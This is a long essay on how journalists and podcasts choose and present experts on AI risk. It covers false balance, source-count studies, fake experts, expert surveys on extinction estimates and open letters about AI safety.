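A supportive quotation is much weaker evidence if the reporter called experts until one agreed, but the article would look the same to readers as if the reporter had called only one. Suppose 60% of experts would support a claim if it were true and 20% if it were false. If the reporter calls one expert at random, that expert's support has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a reader who thought the claim was 10% likely should now think it 25% likely. If the reporter will call up to five experts until one agrees, the chance of finding a supporter is 99% if the claim is true and 67% if it is false. The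 likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the same reader's belief should rise only to 14%.

### Quotation in place of checking

If a reporter wrote that a new model could help terrorists build a weapon, her editor would ask how she knew, but if she attributes the claim to a chief executive, she only has to show that he said it. Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that quotations serve as a form of evidence in news stories and free journalists from the "extra labour of adjudicating". The researchers Aviv Barnoy and Zvi Reich found that reporters often rely on sources without checking their claims, as long as nothing contradicts them. A reporter who has doubts can call someone who disagrees, but this causes problems when one side has much better evidence.

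Carlson also described mutual legitimation, in which experts gain authority by appearing in a respected outlet and the outlet gains authority by quoting them. A television appearance can then persuade the next producer to call. Media coverage also influences scientists, who cite studies covered by the New York Times more often than other studies of equal quality, according to research mentioned in Time. A layperson who checks a researcher's citations for a measure independent of media reputation may therefore be using one that media coverage has also affected.

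Journalists have also changed what they ask experts to do. Albæk and his colleagues found that Danish newspapers' use of researchers increased sevenfold between 1961 and 2001, and that researchers shifted from describing their own findings to commenting on politics and current events. In a later study of three newspapers, Laursen and Trapp found that independent researchers almost never referred to their own research, while people from think tanks usually cited their own evidence. Readers who prefer a professor to a think tank may therefore be choosing the less biased source, but they often get the professor's opinion rather than a research finding.

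Reich told Time that few professions outsource "the problem of knowledge" as much as journalism does. Intelligence services also depend on sources, but they cross-check many of them before reaching a conclusion, while a daily reporter often makes one phone call. Reich wants reporters to build a "shadow board" of specialists for each subject they cover and consult it before deciding whether there is a story. He admits it seems unrealistic to demand higher standards when newsrooms are struggling to maintain current ones.

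### Who gets to speak about AI

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) is the best-known count of sources in AI coverage, though it is now quite old. It analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and similar initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

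The Reuters Institute followed this up in 2019 by looking at academics alone. It counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. More than half of the scholars had no mentions, while the top ten in each country received at least 70% of that country's total. How often other researchers cited a scholar had no statistically significant relationship with how often journalists mentioned them. Ties to industry mattered much more, as the 16% of scholars who had them received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the rest.

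More recent studies disagree about how far companies dominate:

| Study | Coverage | Business | Academics or scientists | Politics or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | 33% | 17% | About 6% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German newspapers, 2022–24 | 30% | 30% | 12% |
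| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% | 33% for all other groups together | |

The second row comes from *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), a study that recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 hand-coded articles. The shares in the table exclude journalists, who supplied 62.6% of the interpretations themselves. Their large share somewhat weakens the idea that reporters merely pass on what sources tell them. Non-scientific experts, such as people from digital rights groups, made up another 17% of the non-journalist voices.

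Zai and colleagues also used software to count the speakers. It classed 33% of all voices, journalists included, as politicians, while human coders had found 3%. The software counted anyone who did something in a story, even if they gave no opinion about AI. Any automated count of who "dominates" a debate could be misleading for the same reason.

The German figures come from *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a preprint by Lüders, Promies and colleagues that covers 905 articles about text-generating AI. Scientists and businesspeople were quoted equally often, but readers may still have heard less about how the systems work than about how to build and sell them. Of the quoted people with relevant expertise, 41% had practical skill in developing AI, 25% assessed its ethical or social consequences, and only 20% studied how it works. The researchers call this classification tentative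 because two coders did not always agree on it. The published version, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026), still finds a shortage of independent assessments of the technology.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found by far the largest share for business. Only 3.5% of the people the New York Times mentioned came from civil society organisations. Part of the difference from Germany may be real, since most of the leading companies are American. But three months of one newspaper is a small sample, and it included stories about the companies' own affairs, such as a lawsuit brought by Musk's company X. Barakat also has an interest in the findings, since she works for a firm that studies the politics of technology and wants journalists to quote a wider range of people.

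Articles that quote fewer critics seem more positive about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious about AI overall but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The choice of sources may not cause the difference, because a reporter covering a routine product launch has less reason to look for a critic than one covering an accident.

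These studies cover AI in general, and the newest articles in the table's four samples are from spring 2024, so the studies cannot show who spoke about extinction during the panic of September 2026.

### Godfathers and outside experts

A reporter has only a few words to explain why a source is worth hearing. "Godfather of AI", the usual label for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, is short and marks the speaker as important. It leaves out that the three men developed the neural networks behind modern AI, decades after other researchers had founded the field. It also omits the speaker's current job and whether he has studied the risk he is discussing. News outlets have used the label for both LeCun and Hinton, who disagree about the risk of extinction, so readers can't use it to choose between them.

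Other labels rank people less directly. Barakat found that the New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts", while one article described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley as an "outside expert". A reader could easily think this meant the professor was outside the subject, rather than outside the industry. "Former OpenAI researcher" is also vague, since it could describe someone who led a safety team for years or someone who spent a few months on an unrelated product.

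### Why the experts in demand may forecast worse

If editors dropped pundits who kept getting things wrong, fame would be a useful sign of accuracy. To test this, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, in a project that ran for about 20 years. According to a summary of the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, the forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock could then compare their forecasts with what happened.

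Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were on average little better than chance, and that well-known experts did worse than obscure ones. "Experts in demand", he wrote in a passage quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, "were more overconfident than their colleagues". Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Hedgehogs forecast worse, particularly on their own specialities, but they tell clear stories with few caveats, which, according to Time, the press prefers. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview for Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident.

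The pattern could arise even if fame did not make anybody worse. If a producer books anyone whose combined knowledge and showmanship pass some threshold, a very entertaining guest can know fairly little, but a dull one has to know a great deal. Among the guests who appear, the duller ones would then tend to be better informed, even if knowledge and showmanship were unrelated among experts as a whole.

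Tetlock's result is a weak guide to any particular person. In his 2005 book, the correlation between a balanced style of thinking and being little known was only 0.28, so plenty of balanced thinkers were well known. He also thought cause and effect ran both ways, since overconfident people probably seek attention as well as attract it. Experts also do more than forecast, and Collins and Evans point out that economists who predict inflation badly still know more than anyone else about how an economy works.

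Tetlock's experts also did not forecast technology. Cautious forecasters, including the superforecasters, have recently underestimated AI progress. Someone who had confidently predicted rapid progress from the single idea that larger models keep getting better would have been right, despite looking like a typical hedgehog.

### Experts who do not exist

Some experts quoted in the press are invented. A journalist who needs a comment can post a request on a service such as ResponseSource, which passes it to public relations people, who send back quotations. If the journalist uses one, the expert's company is named in a newspaper and may get a link to its website, which helps the site rank higher in search results. Chatbots have made it possible to answer such requests in minutes on almost any subject.

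*Virtual reality* (Waugh, 2025), an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, describes a "biochemist and science educator" called Rebecca Leigh who had commented on avocados, budgeting and business degrees. When Press Gazette asked for a photograph of her with a hand in front of her face, which is difficult to produce with an image generator, she stopped replying. The essay-writing company that listed her later said the name and photograph were not real.

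In another case, a BBC article about how AI systems respond to Rorschach inkblots quoted Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychologist, who said that an AI's answer may resemble a human's because "its training data mirrors our collective visual culture". Waugh found that she was not on British professional registers, and she would not provide any credentials. He did not say then whether she was real, but he later wrote in *Named* (Waugh, 2026) that she does not exist. Her comment on AI was sensible, so a reader had no way to notice anything wrong.

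Waugh (2025) reports in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* that publishers deleted or amended dozens of stories after the first investigation. By January 2026, Press Gazette had listed more than 50 apparently fake experts with over 1,000 appearances between them. One request service, Pressflow, had rejected 25 of 37 new applicants in a single surge because it doubted they were genuine.

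Most of the people on Waugh's list commented on lifestyle topics, and there is little sign that invented experts have much influence on the debate about AI risk. The main speakers in that debate appear on stage and have long public careers. Real people who exaggerate what they know are probably a bigger problem, and Waugh's list doesn't include them. They are also harder to catch, because a journalist can use a video call to confirm that a consultant exists but not that he understands AI.

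### The case for quoting the company

Reporters have a good answer to some of the criticism they receive for quoting industry sources. If a story about an unreleased model quoted only independent professors, it would usually rely on people who had never used the model. Fairness also requires a reporter to let a company respond to claims about its product. The Reuters Institute acknowledged that academics with industry ties may get more media mentions partly because technology companies have hired many of the academics whom journalists were already quoting. One British reporter complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

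Company staff have access to unreleased models, which is a good reason to quote them about what a model did in a test. It is a weaker reason to ask them whether society can cope with the model, since that is outside most of their fields. Employees who know about a worrying test result may also need permission to mention it.

A reporter with more time can interview many experts instead of choosing between the company and a professor. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for the journal Science, told Time that he tries to keep talking to people until he hears nothing new. He can't say which of ten leading virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom their colleagues respect and ask them about a claim one of them has made. When new COVID variants appeared, he sometimes felt that he had more of the relevant information than any of the researchers he interviewed.

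The same method would work well for a claim about what an AI model can do, if the reporter could reach the developers, outside testers and rival companies before the deadline. It would work less well for a claim about extinction, because the experts would still disagree after the reporter had stopped hearing new arguments.

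## False balance, and fair balance when experts disagree

When experts disagree, reporters usually quote one person from each side. This is fair when the two sides have similar support, but when the evidence or expert opinion favors one side, it creates false balance, which means presenting the two sides as equally supported when they are not. In 2018, for example, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate a climate change denier on whether climate change is real. Read refused because scientists had settled the question, and the station held the debate with another guest.

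### Two comments against a complete count

False balance might do little harm if the audience knew how many experts were on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this first with film reviews. In three online experiments, Americans saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, then estimated each film's overall score on Metacritic, which combines reviews into a rating out of 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and disagreed about the other five. Some participants saw only the counts, while others also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

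Participants who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed on and films that divided critics, even though the excerpts should have made little difference, because the counts already included those two reviews. The effect was fairly small in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Even in the third, participants who read the excerpts still knew that critics liked the good films, giving them an average estimate of 84.0, compared with 88.9 without the excerpts.

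Koehler then turned to economics, using the published votes of a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements and the percentage of the panel that agreed, was uncertain or disagreed. Some also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. Among other things, participants estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panellists would share an opinion. Anyone can work this out by squaring the three shares and adding them, which for the carbon tax gives 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%:

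| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two panellists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

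Participants who read a comment from an economist who agreed with a statement and another from one who disagreed perceived less agreement among economists about carbon taxes and taxi fares. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on these two topics to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. Across all four statements, support for relying on the economists averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the agreeing economist's comment came first and 2.87 when the dissenter's came first.

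One possible explanation is that people don't allow for how a journalist chose the quotations. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. Another possibility is that seeing two opposed experts leads readers to divide all expert opinion into two camps and settle somewhere near the middle. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

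Koehler's findings on films and economics may not apply to climate change, let alone AI, and earlier experiments with science news gave mixed results. Koehler describes a 2004 study by Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee in which adding a comment from a disagreeing scientist had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was. People with firm opinions may also find it easier to dismiss a dissenter than Koehler's participants did, since few of those participants probably felt strongly about topics such as taxi fares.

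### Telling readers where most experts stand

The standard remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling the audience what most experts think or what most of the evidence supports. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. Participants read a contrarian's claims, such as that climate change is not a problem, either alone or alongside a climate scientist's views. In both cases, they came away underestimating how much experts agree.

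The contrarian's expertise made no difference to this result, which suggests that audiences don't discount unqualified speakers. Rapp's explanation, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, is that people tend to believe whatever they can easily recall, so a claim gains credibility just by appearing in the news.

However, participants who then read a statement about the expert consensus did not perceive less agreement among experts, and some became more convinced that climate change is a problem. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) reports that the researchers hope journalists can use such statements while still "allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

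This is compatible with Koehler's finding that two comments swayed participants even when they had a complete count in front of them. Everyone in his experiments saw the count, so he measured only the distortion that remained after people had it, whereas Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement helps people who have just read a contrarian. A plain sentence may also be easier to use than a table of percentages. Koehler mentions research by Graham Dixon and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which figures about expert agreement worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

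Television producers can also invite more guests from the larger side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 students in Germany. The students read about a made-up disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. In some versions three advocates faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one.

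The discussion made students less willing to get vaccinated, and outnumbering the deniers did not reliably help, even when all the advocates spoke. Inattention does not seem to explain this, since about 80% of students could recall exactly how many advocates had taken part. A short explanation of false balance before the discussion helped a little. On one standard measure, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in how students' intentions changed in the second experiment and 2% in the third. A rebuttal from the advocates helped more, accounting for about 8% and 13%.

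The warning described false balance in general, so students had to decide whether the discussion was an example of it. A broadcaster could conveniently show the same text before every debate. But Schmid and colleagues tested the warning only on a lopsided debate. If it were shown before a debate on a question that divides experts, it might lead viewers to distrust a fair programme.

False balance misleads some audiences more than others, and the benefits of science coverage fade. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that falsely balanced coverage lowered perceived scientific agreement about climate change more among supporters of free markets. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a four-round experiment with Americans, 2,898 of whom took part in the last round. Science coverage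 of climate change affected their beliefs, but the effects wore off with time and when people read sceptical opinion pieces, so one sentence in one article probably has no lasting effect.

### Which questions about AI have a majority view

People who think fears of extinction are baseless could call a debate between LeCun and Bengio false balance because Bengio gets half the time, and people who think the danger is obvious could object to LeCun's half. In climate science, a reporter can settle this kind of argument by looking up what experts think. In AI, whether equal time is false balance depends on which question is being debated.

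On some questions a two-sided report would be misleading. About three-quarters of the specialists in Field's survey thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a programme with one guest on each side debating whether such concern is respectable would misrepresent them. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study also had a fairly clear view of who should act. They considered AI developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the general public the most vulnerable to them.

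Averaging a panel's estimates can also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The Delphi experts' mean estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, but individual experts could have given anything from 0% to 100%. A reporter who wrote that "experts put the risk at between 17% and 26%" would be presenting a range of opinions as agreement.

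Opinions differ most about extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates from well-known people, including 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio, more than 95% from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figures are second-hand, and the speakers did not share a definition of catastrophe or a deadline. The list also leans towards worried people, as none of the eight gives a figure below 10%.

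A two-sided report on extinction accurately shows that eminent researchers disagree, but most of them hold views between the two extremes. If audiences settle near the midpoint of two opposed guests, as Koehler suspected, a debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun would leave them thinking that the chance of extinction is about 50%, which is ten times the median answer in the large survey by Grace and colleagues.

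Reporting only the median would mislead people in the other direction. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, 1,321 researchers answered the question on which the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. At least half of them therefore gave 5% or less. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the more worried half must have averaged at least:

(16.2% − 0.5 × 5%) ÷ 0.5 = 27.4%

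Rapp compares climate science to a case in which 99 doctors tell a patient to have life-saving surgery and one disagrees. If the doctors were as divided as AI experts are, half would put the patient's risk of death at 5% or less, and the other half would give an average of 27% or more. Most of the doctors would expect the patient to live, but a patient who was told only that would have good reason to be angry.

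Another problem with treating any majority view on extinction from AI as a consensus is that estimates of this risk have no evidence behind them comparable to the evidence on climate change. Climate scientists agree because they have examined a great deal of evidence, so people who can't examine it themselves can reasonably rely on how many of those scientists agree. Even if 97% of AI researchers agreed about extinction, their agreement would deserve less trust.

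### A sentence about "most AI experts"

In April 2026 the Washington Post ran a story about campaigners who recruit online creators to warn about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran it, as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Post wrote that most AI experts in academia and industry say there is "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". Imundo and Rapp recommend this kind of weight-of-evidence statement, and the story includes it alongside quotes from many alarmed people. However, the story cites no survey for the statement and doesn't attribute it to any particular expert.

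The word "imminent" makes the sentence easier to defend. Some people do make such claims. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Most surveyed experts probably think this very unlikely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the panel to take until 2050 to agree that AGI exists, if it ever agreed, which is hard to reconcile with extinction by 2030.

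"No scientific support" is a much stronger claim than "unlikely", and the surveys do not back it up. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% presumably thinks there is some reason to worry. The closest survey question may be Field's, where only 43% of a small sample of specialists agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Agreement would probably have been higher if the question had added "imminent" and lower if it had added "no scientific support".

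The sentence also describes what most experts "say", which is hard to know. Reporters who go by public statements rely largely on the small group of experts whom other reporters already quote.

A more accurate version might be: "In a 2023 survey, at least half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or less, but many gave much higher figures." This is longer and less exciting than the original, but it has a date and readers can look it up. The date matters because opinions may have changed since. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation and AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown drew far more public attention to the risk in September 2026. A few prominent statements don't show what most researchers think, but they are a good reason to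 survey researchers again.

If readers rely on weight-of-evidence statements as much as Imundo and Rapp's participants did, an incorrect statement could do more damage than a badly chosen pair of quotations. Readers may know that a quoted expert is giving an opinion, but they are likely to take a statement about what most experts think as the reporter's own finding.

### Doomers, optimists and everyone else

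News stories often present AI risk as a contest between "doomers", who expect a catastrophe, and optimists, who expect AI to make everyone richer and healthier. This leaves out many of the risks that experts rate highly. Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to assume that organisations and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks. The panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Two of them, dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, fit the doomers' side reasonably well. The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

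It also leaves out harm that is already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems, loss of privacy and fraud with faked voices or videos. Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Post that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field. In Hickok's view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hickok's organisation works on those effects and would benefit if they got more attention, but this doesn't make the complaint wrong.

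A third omission is the view that AI will transform society more slowly than either camp expects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but largely ignore the obstacles. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, and concentrate on slowing AI down because they also expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. A debate between an executive and one of these critics can therefore look balanced even though both guests share the most important assumption, that the obstacles will do little to slow AI's effects.

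On the opposite view, existing professions and rules are fixed, and AI has to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI and the obstacles seriously, and they use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that new drugs still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask whether anyone can safely speed them up.

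Their article also announces a new research organisation devoted to this position, so they gain if readers agree that others have neglected it, though they acknowledge that other people already work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects that utopian and dystopian accounts both treat AI as something like a separate species. Sinha similarly complains that panic about rogue machines and hype about miracles both depend on misleading metaphors and misdirect public concern.

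Whether the concern is misdirected depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and criticizing metaphors can't settle that. A reporter with 600 words has to leave most positions out, and a story about extinction does not need a paragraph on biased hiring software. The two-camp format is a bigger problem when a story claims to cover the risks of AI in general. Campaigners and companies have also helped create the format. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, observed that rival factions often promoted their own views without acknowledging that others existed.

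### What a list of signatures shows

Because surveys are slow and rarely make the news, the public often learns what experts think from open letters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it, and even a few signatures from people that eminent are good evidence that outsiders weren't the only ones worried about extinction. But the statement gave no probability, and people who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could both sign it, so it was poor evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

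In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton and Bengio but also Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The total measures public support for the campaign, so readers can't infer expert opinion from it. The statement also did not define scientific consensus, which would matter a great deal if a government adopted it.

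*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November 2026, had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. Visitors to the statement's website can add their names and confirm by email. The signatories displayed there include well-known AI researchers, but also about a dozen mathematicians, the novelist who wrote *Chocolat* and a former prime minister of Nepal. Three of the mathematicians have won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, but this does not specially qualify them to judge a company's safety policies.

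Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Their differences make their agreement more informative in one respect, because people in rival camps are less likely to have copied each other.

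But they may have agreed to the same words for different reasons. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A supporter of faster AI could take this to mean that Anthropic wants strict rules that hurt its competitors. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Both could sign in good conscience while disagreeing about how strict the rules should be.

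A signature count also lacks a denominator, the number of people who could have signed. Suppose there are 20,000 experts on AI. If 60% of them agree with a letter, it has 12,000 potential signatories, and if only 10% agree, it has 2,000. An energetic organiser could collect 1,000 signatures in either case, so reaching 1,000 shows almost nothing about which is true. If everyone who signed is an expert, it shows only that at least 5% of the experts agree. Opponents of climate policy have used the same weakness. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition denying that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming, but they were well under 1% of Americans with such degrees.

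The people who choose to take part can differ a great deal from everyone else. Before the Harvard event on existential risk, the audience gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, about three times the average among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. The Harvard survey was worded slightly differently and took place more than two years later, but people who go to a talk on existential risk are also likely to be more worried than most. Surveys of experts have a milder form of this problem, because many researchers don't reply. Readers can allow for this in Grace and colleagues' survey, which includes the response rate, but not in a letter that lists only the people who agreed to sign.

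## How podcasts and long interviews build trust

A guest on a long podcast can talk for an hour or even three, usually with no opponent in the room, and doesn't depend on a reporter to pick the right sentence. The host chooses the guest and then cuts the best moments into short videos for people who will never hear the rest. All of this can make an audience trust a speaker more without giving it any evidence that the speaker is right.

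### The size of the audience

Coleman (2025), in *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, reports a Pew survey from August 2025 in which 32% of American adults got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. News podcasts reach fewer people elsewhere. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, puts the weekly audience at 11%. Creators, also known as influencers, have a larger audience. These are people who publish mainly on social media and video platforms, and many of them also host podcasts. Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) surveyed 1,092 American adults and 1,009 teenagers in February 2026, and found that most of them got some news this way:

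| Source | Who answered | What they use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | American adults, 2025 | Any podcast in the past year | 54% |
| Coleman | American adults, 2025 | News from podcasts at least sometimes | 32% |
| Reuters Institute | Adults in 48 markets, 2026 | News podcasts each week | 11% |
| Reuters Institute | Adults in 48 markets, 2026 | Creators who focus on news, each week | 27% |
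| Reuters Institute | Adults in 48 markets, 2026 | News from creators of any kind, each week | 46% |
| Media Insight Project | Americans aged 13 and over, 2026 | News from influencers at least sometimes | 57% |
| Media Insight Project | Americans aged 13 to 17, 2026 | News from influencers at least sometimes | 81% |

The last two figures include people who get only celebrity or health news from influencers. Among Americans aged 13 and over, 44% get national news from influencers.

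Television is still well ahead of podcasts as a news source. In August 2026, 63% of American adults got news from it at least sometimes, according to Atske (2026), in *News Platform Fact Sheet*. But podcasts now account for 40% of the time Americans spend listening to speech, narrowly ahead of talk radio at 39%, according to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*. Only 3% of the Reuters Institute's respondents said that news creators met all their news needs, and people who follow creators use more traditional media than average. Someone who hears a frightening podcast about AI will therefore often see ordinary news coverage of the subject too.

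A few podcast hosts have larger audiences than most newspapers. *The Joe Rogan Experience*, hosted by a comedian and martial arts commentator, was the top podcast of 2025 on Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, according to Pew Research Center's *Young Americans’ experiences with news*. One-fifth of a sample of Americans came across news or commentary from Rogan in the week after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, RTÉ reported, though some of them had probably seen only a clip.

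### How guests get on the show

Newspaper reporters need an editor's approval to quote a crank, but many podcast hosts have no editor. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) gives the example of Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News anchor who interviewed Nick Fuentes, often described as an antisemitic white nationalist. The interview, which would have been hard for Carlson to broadcast on Fox, had 7.2 million views on YouTube alone.

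Stocking and Odabaş (2024), in *Most Top-Ranked Podcasts Bring On Guests*, counted the guests on 434 top-ranked American podcasts. They used a language model to pull the guests' names from the descriptions of about 24,000 episodes released in 2022. The shows had 7,212 guests, and the 22% who appeared more than once made up about half of all appearances.

Sixteen people went on at least six different shows. They included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, several comedians and Elon Musk, who went on seven. Many also went on Rogan's show that year, though the share is 44% in the summary and 14 of the 16 in the main text. Like repeated newspaper quotations, these bookings may not be independent judgements, since later hosts may invite guests because they did well on earlier shows.

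The count covers guests of all kinds and stops at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to who speaks about AI now. The largest shows have interviewed both people who build AI and people who fear it. Rogan has interviewed Musk several times, Sam Altman in 2023, and in 2025 Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular interview podcast, has had long conversations with Altman, Amodei, LeCun and Yudkowsky. These examples are too few to show which side gets more time.

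Podcast titles have the same problem as newspaper labels, and they are also written to attract clicks. In 2025 *The Diary of a CEO*, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, billed Hinton as "Godfather of AI" and Yampolskiy as "The AI Safety Expert". Yampolskiy does research AI safety, but the label could lead a newcomer to think that his 99.9% estimate is typical of the field, when half of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave 5% or less.

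### Murray's complaint and Smith's reply

Time reports that Douglas Murray, a conservative British commentator, objected to Rogan's choice of guests when he appeared on Rogan's show with the comedian Dave Smith on April 10, 2025. Murray asked why Rogan had invited an amateur historian who considered Winston Churchill, not Hitler, "the chief villain" of the Second World War. He also asked why Smith had been on to talk for hours about Israel and Ukraine, and why the show so often featured people who had "appointed themselves experts".

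Smith called this elitist and "quite anti-democratic in spirit". He asked whether only experts should be allowed opinions on war. He argued that outsiders like him had been right about school closures and the origin of COVID-19, and that the experts had been wrong. He also asked whether Murray was an expert on any of this. It was a fair question, since Murray had made his name partly by attacking elite institutions.

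Murray's case does not depend on his own credentials. When millions of people listen to a show and few can check a historian's claims, the host's choice of guests is almost their only protection. Knowledge also makes a measurable difference on some questions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a sample of the educated public did much worse than both the experts and the superforecasters.

Smith's case is strongest where the experts have been wrong. Murray conceded in a later newspaper column that experts had made serious mistakes and that public distrust was "inevitable", but denied that this meant expertise did not exist. Experts have made mistakes about AI too, such as badly underestimating its progress in mathematics. A host who insisted on credentials would have turned away Yudkowsky, who never went to university but was writing about the danger of superhuman AI long before Hinton began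 warning the public. Whether or not he is right, many credentialed researchers now take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously.

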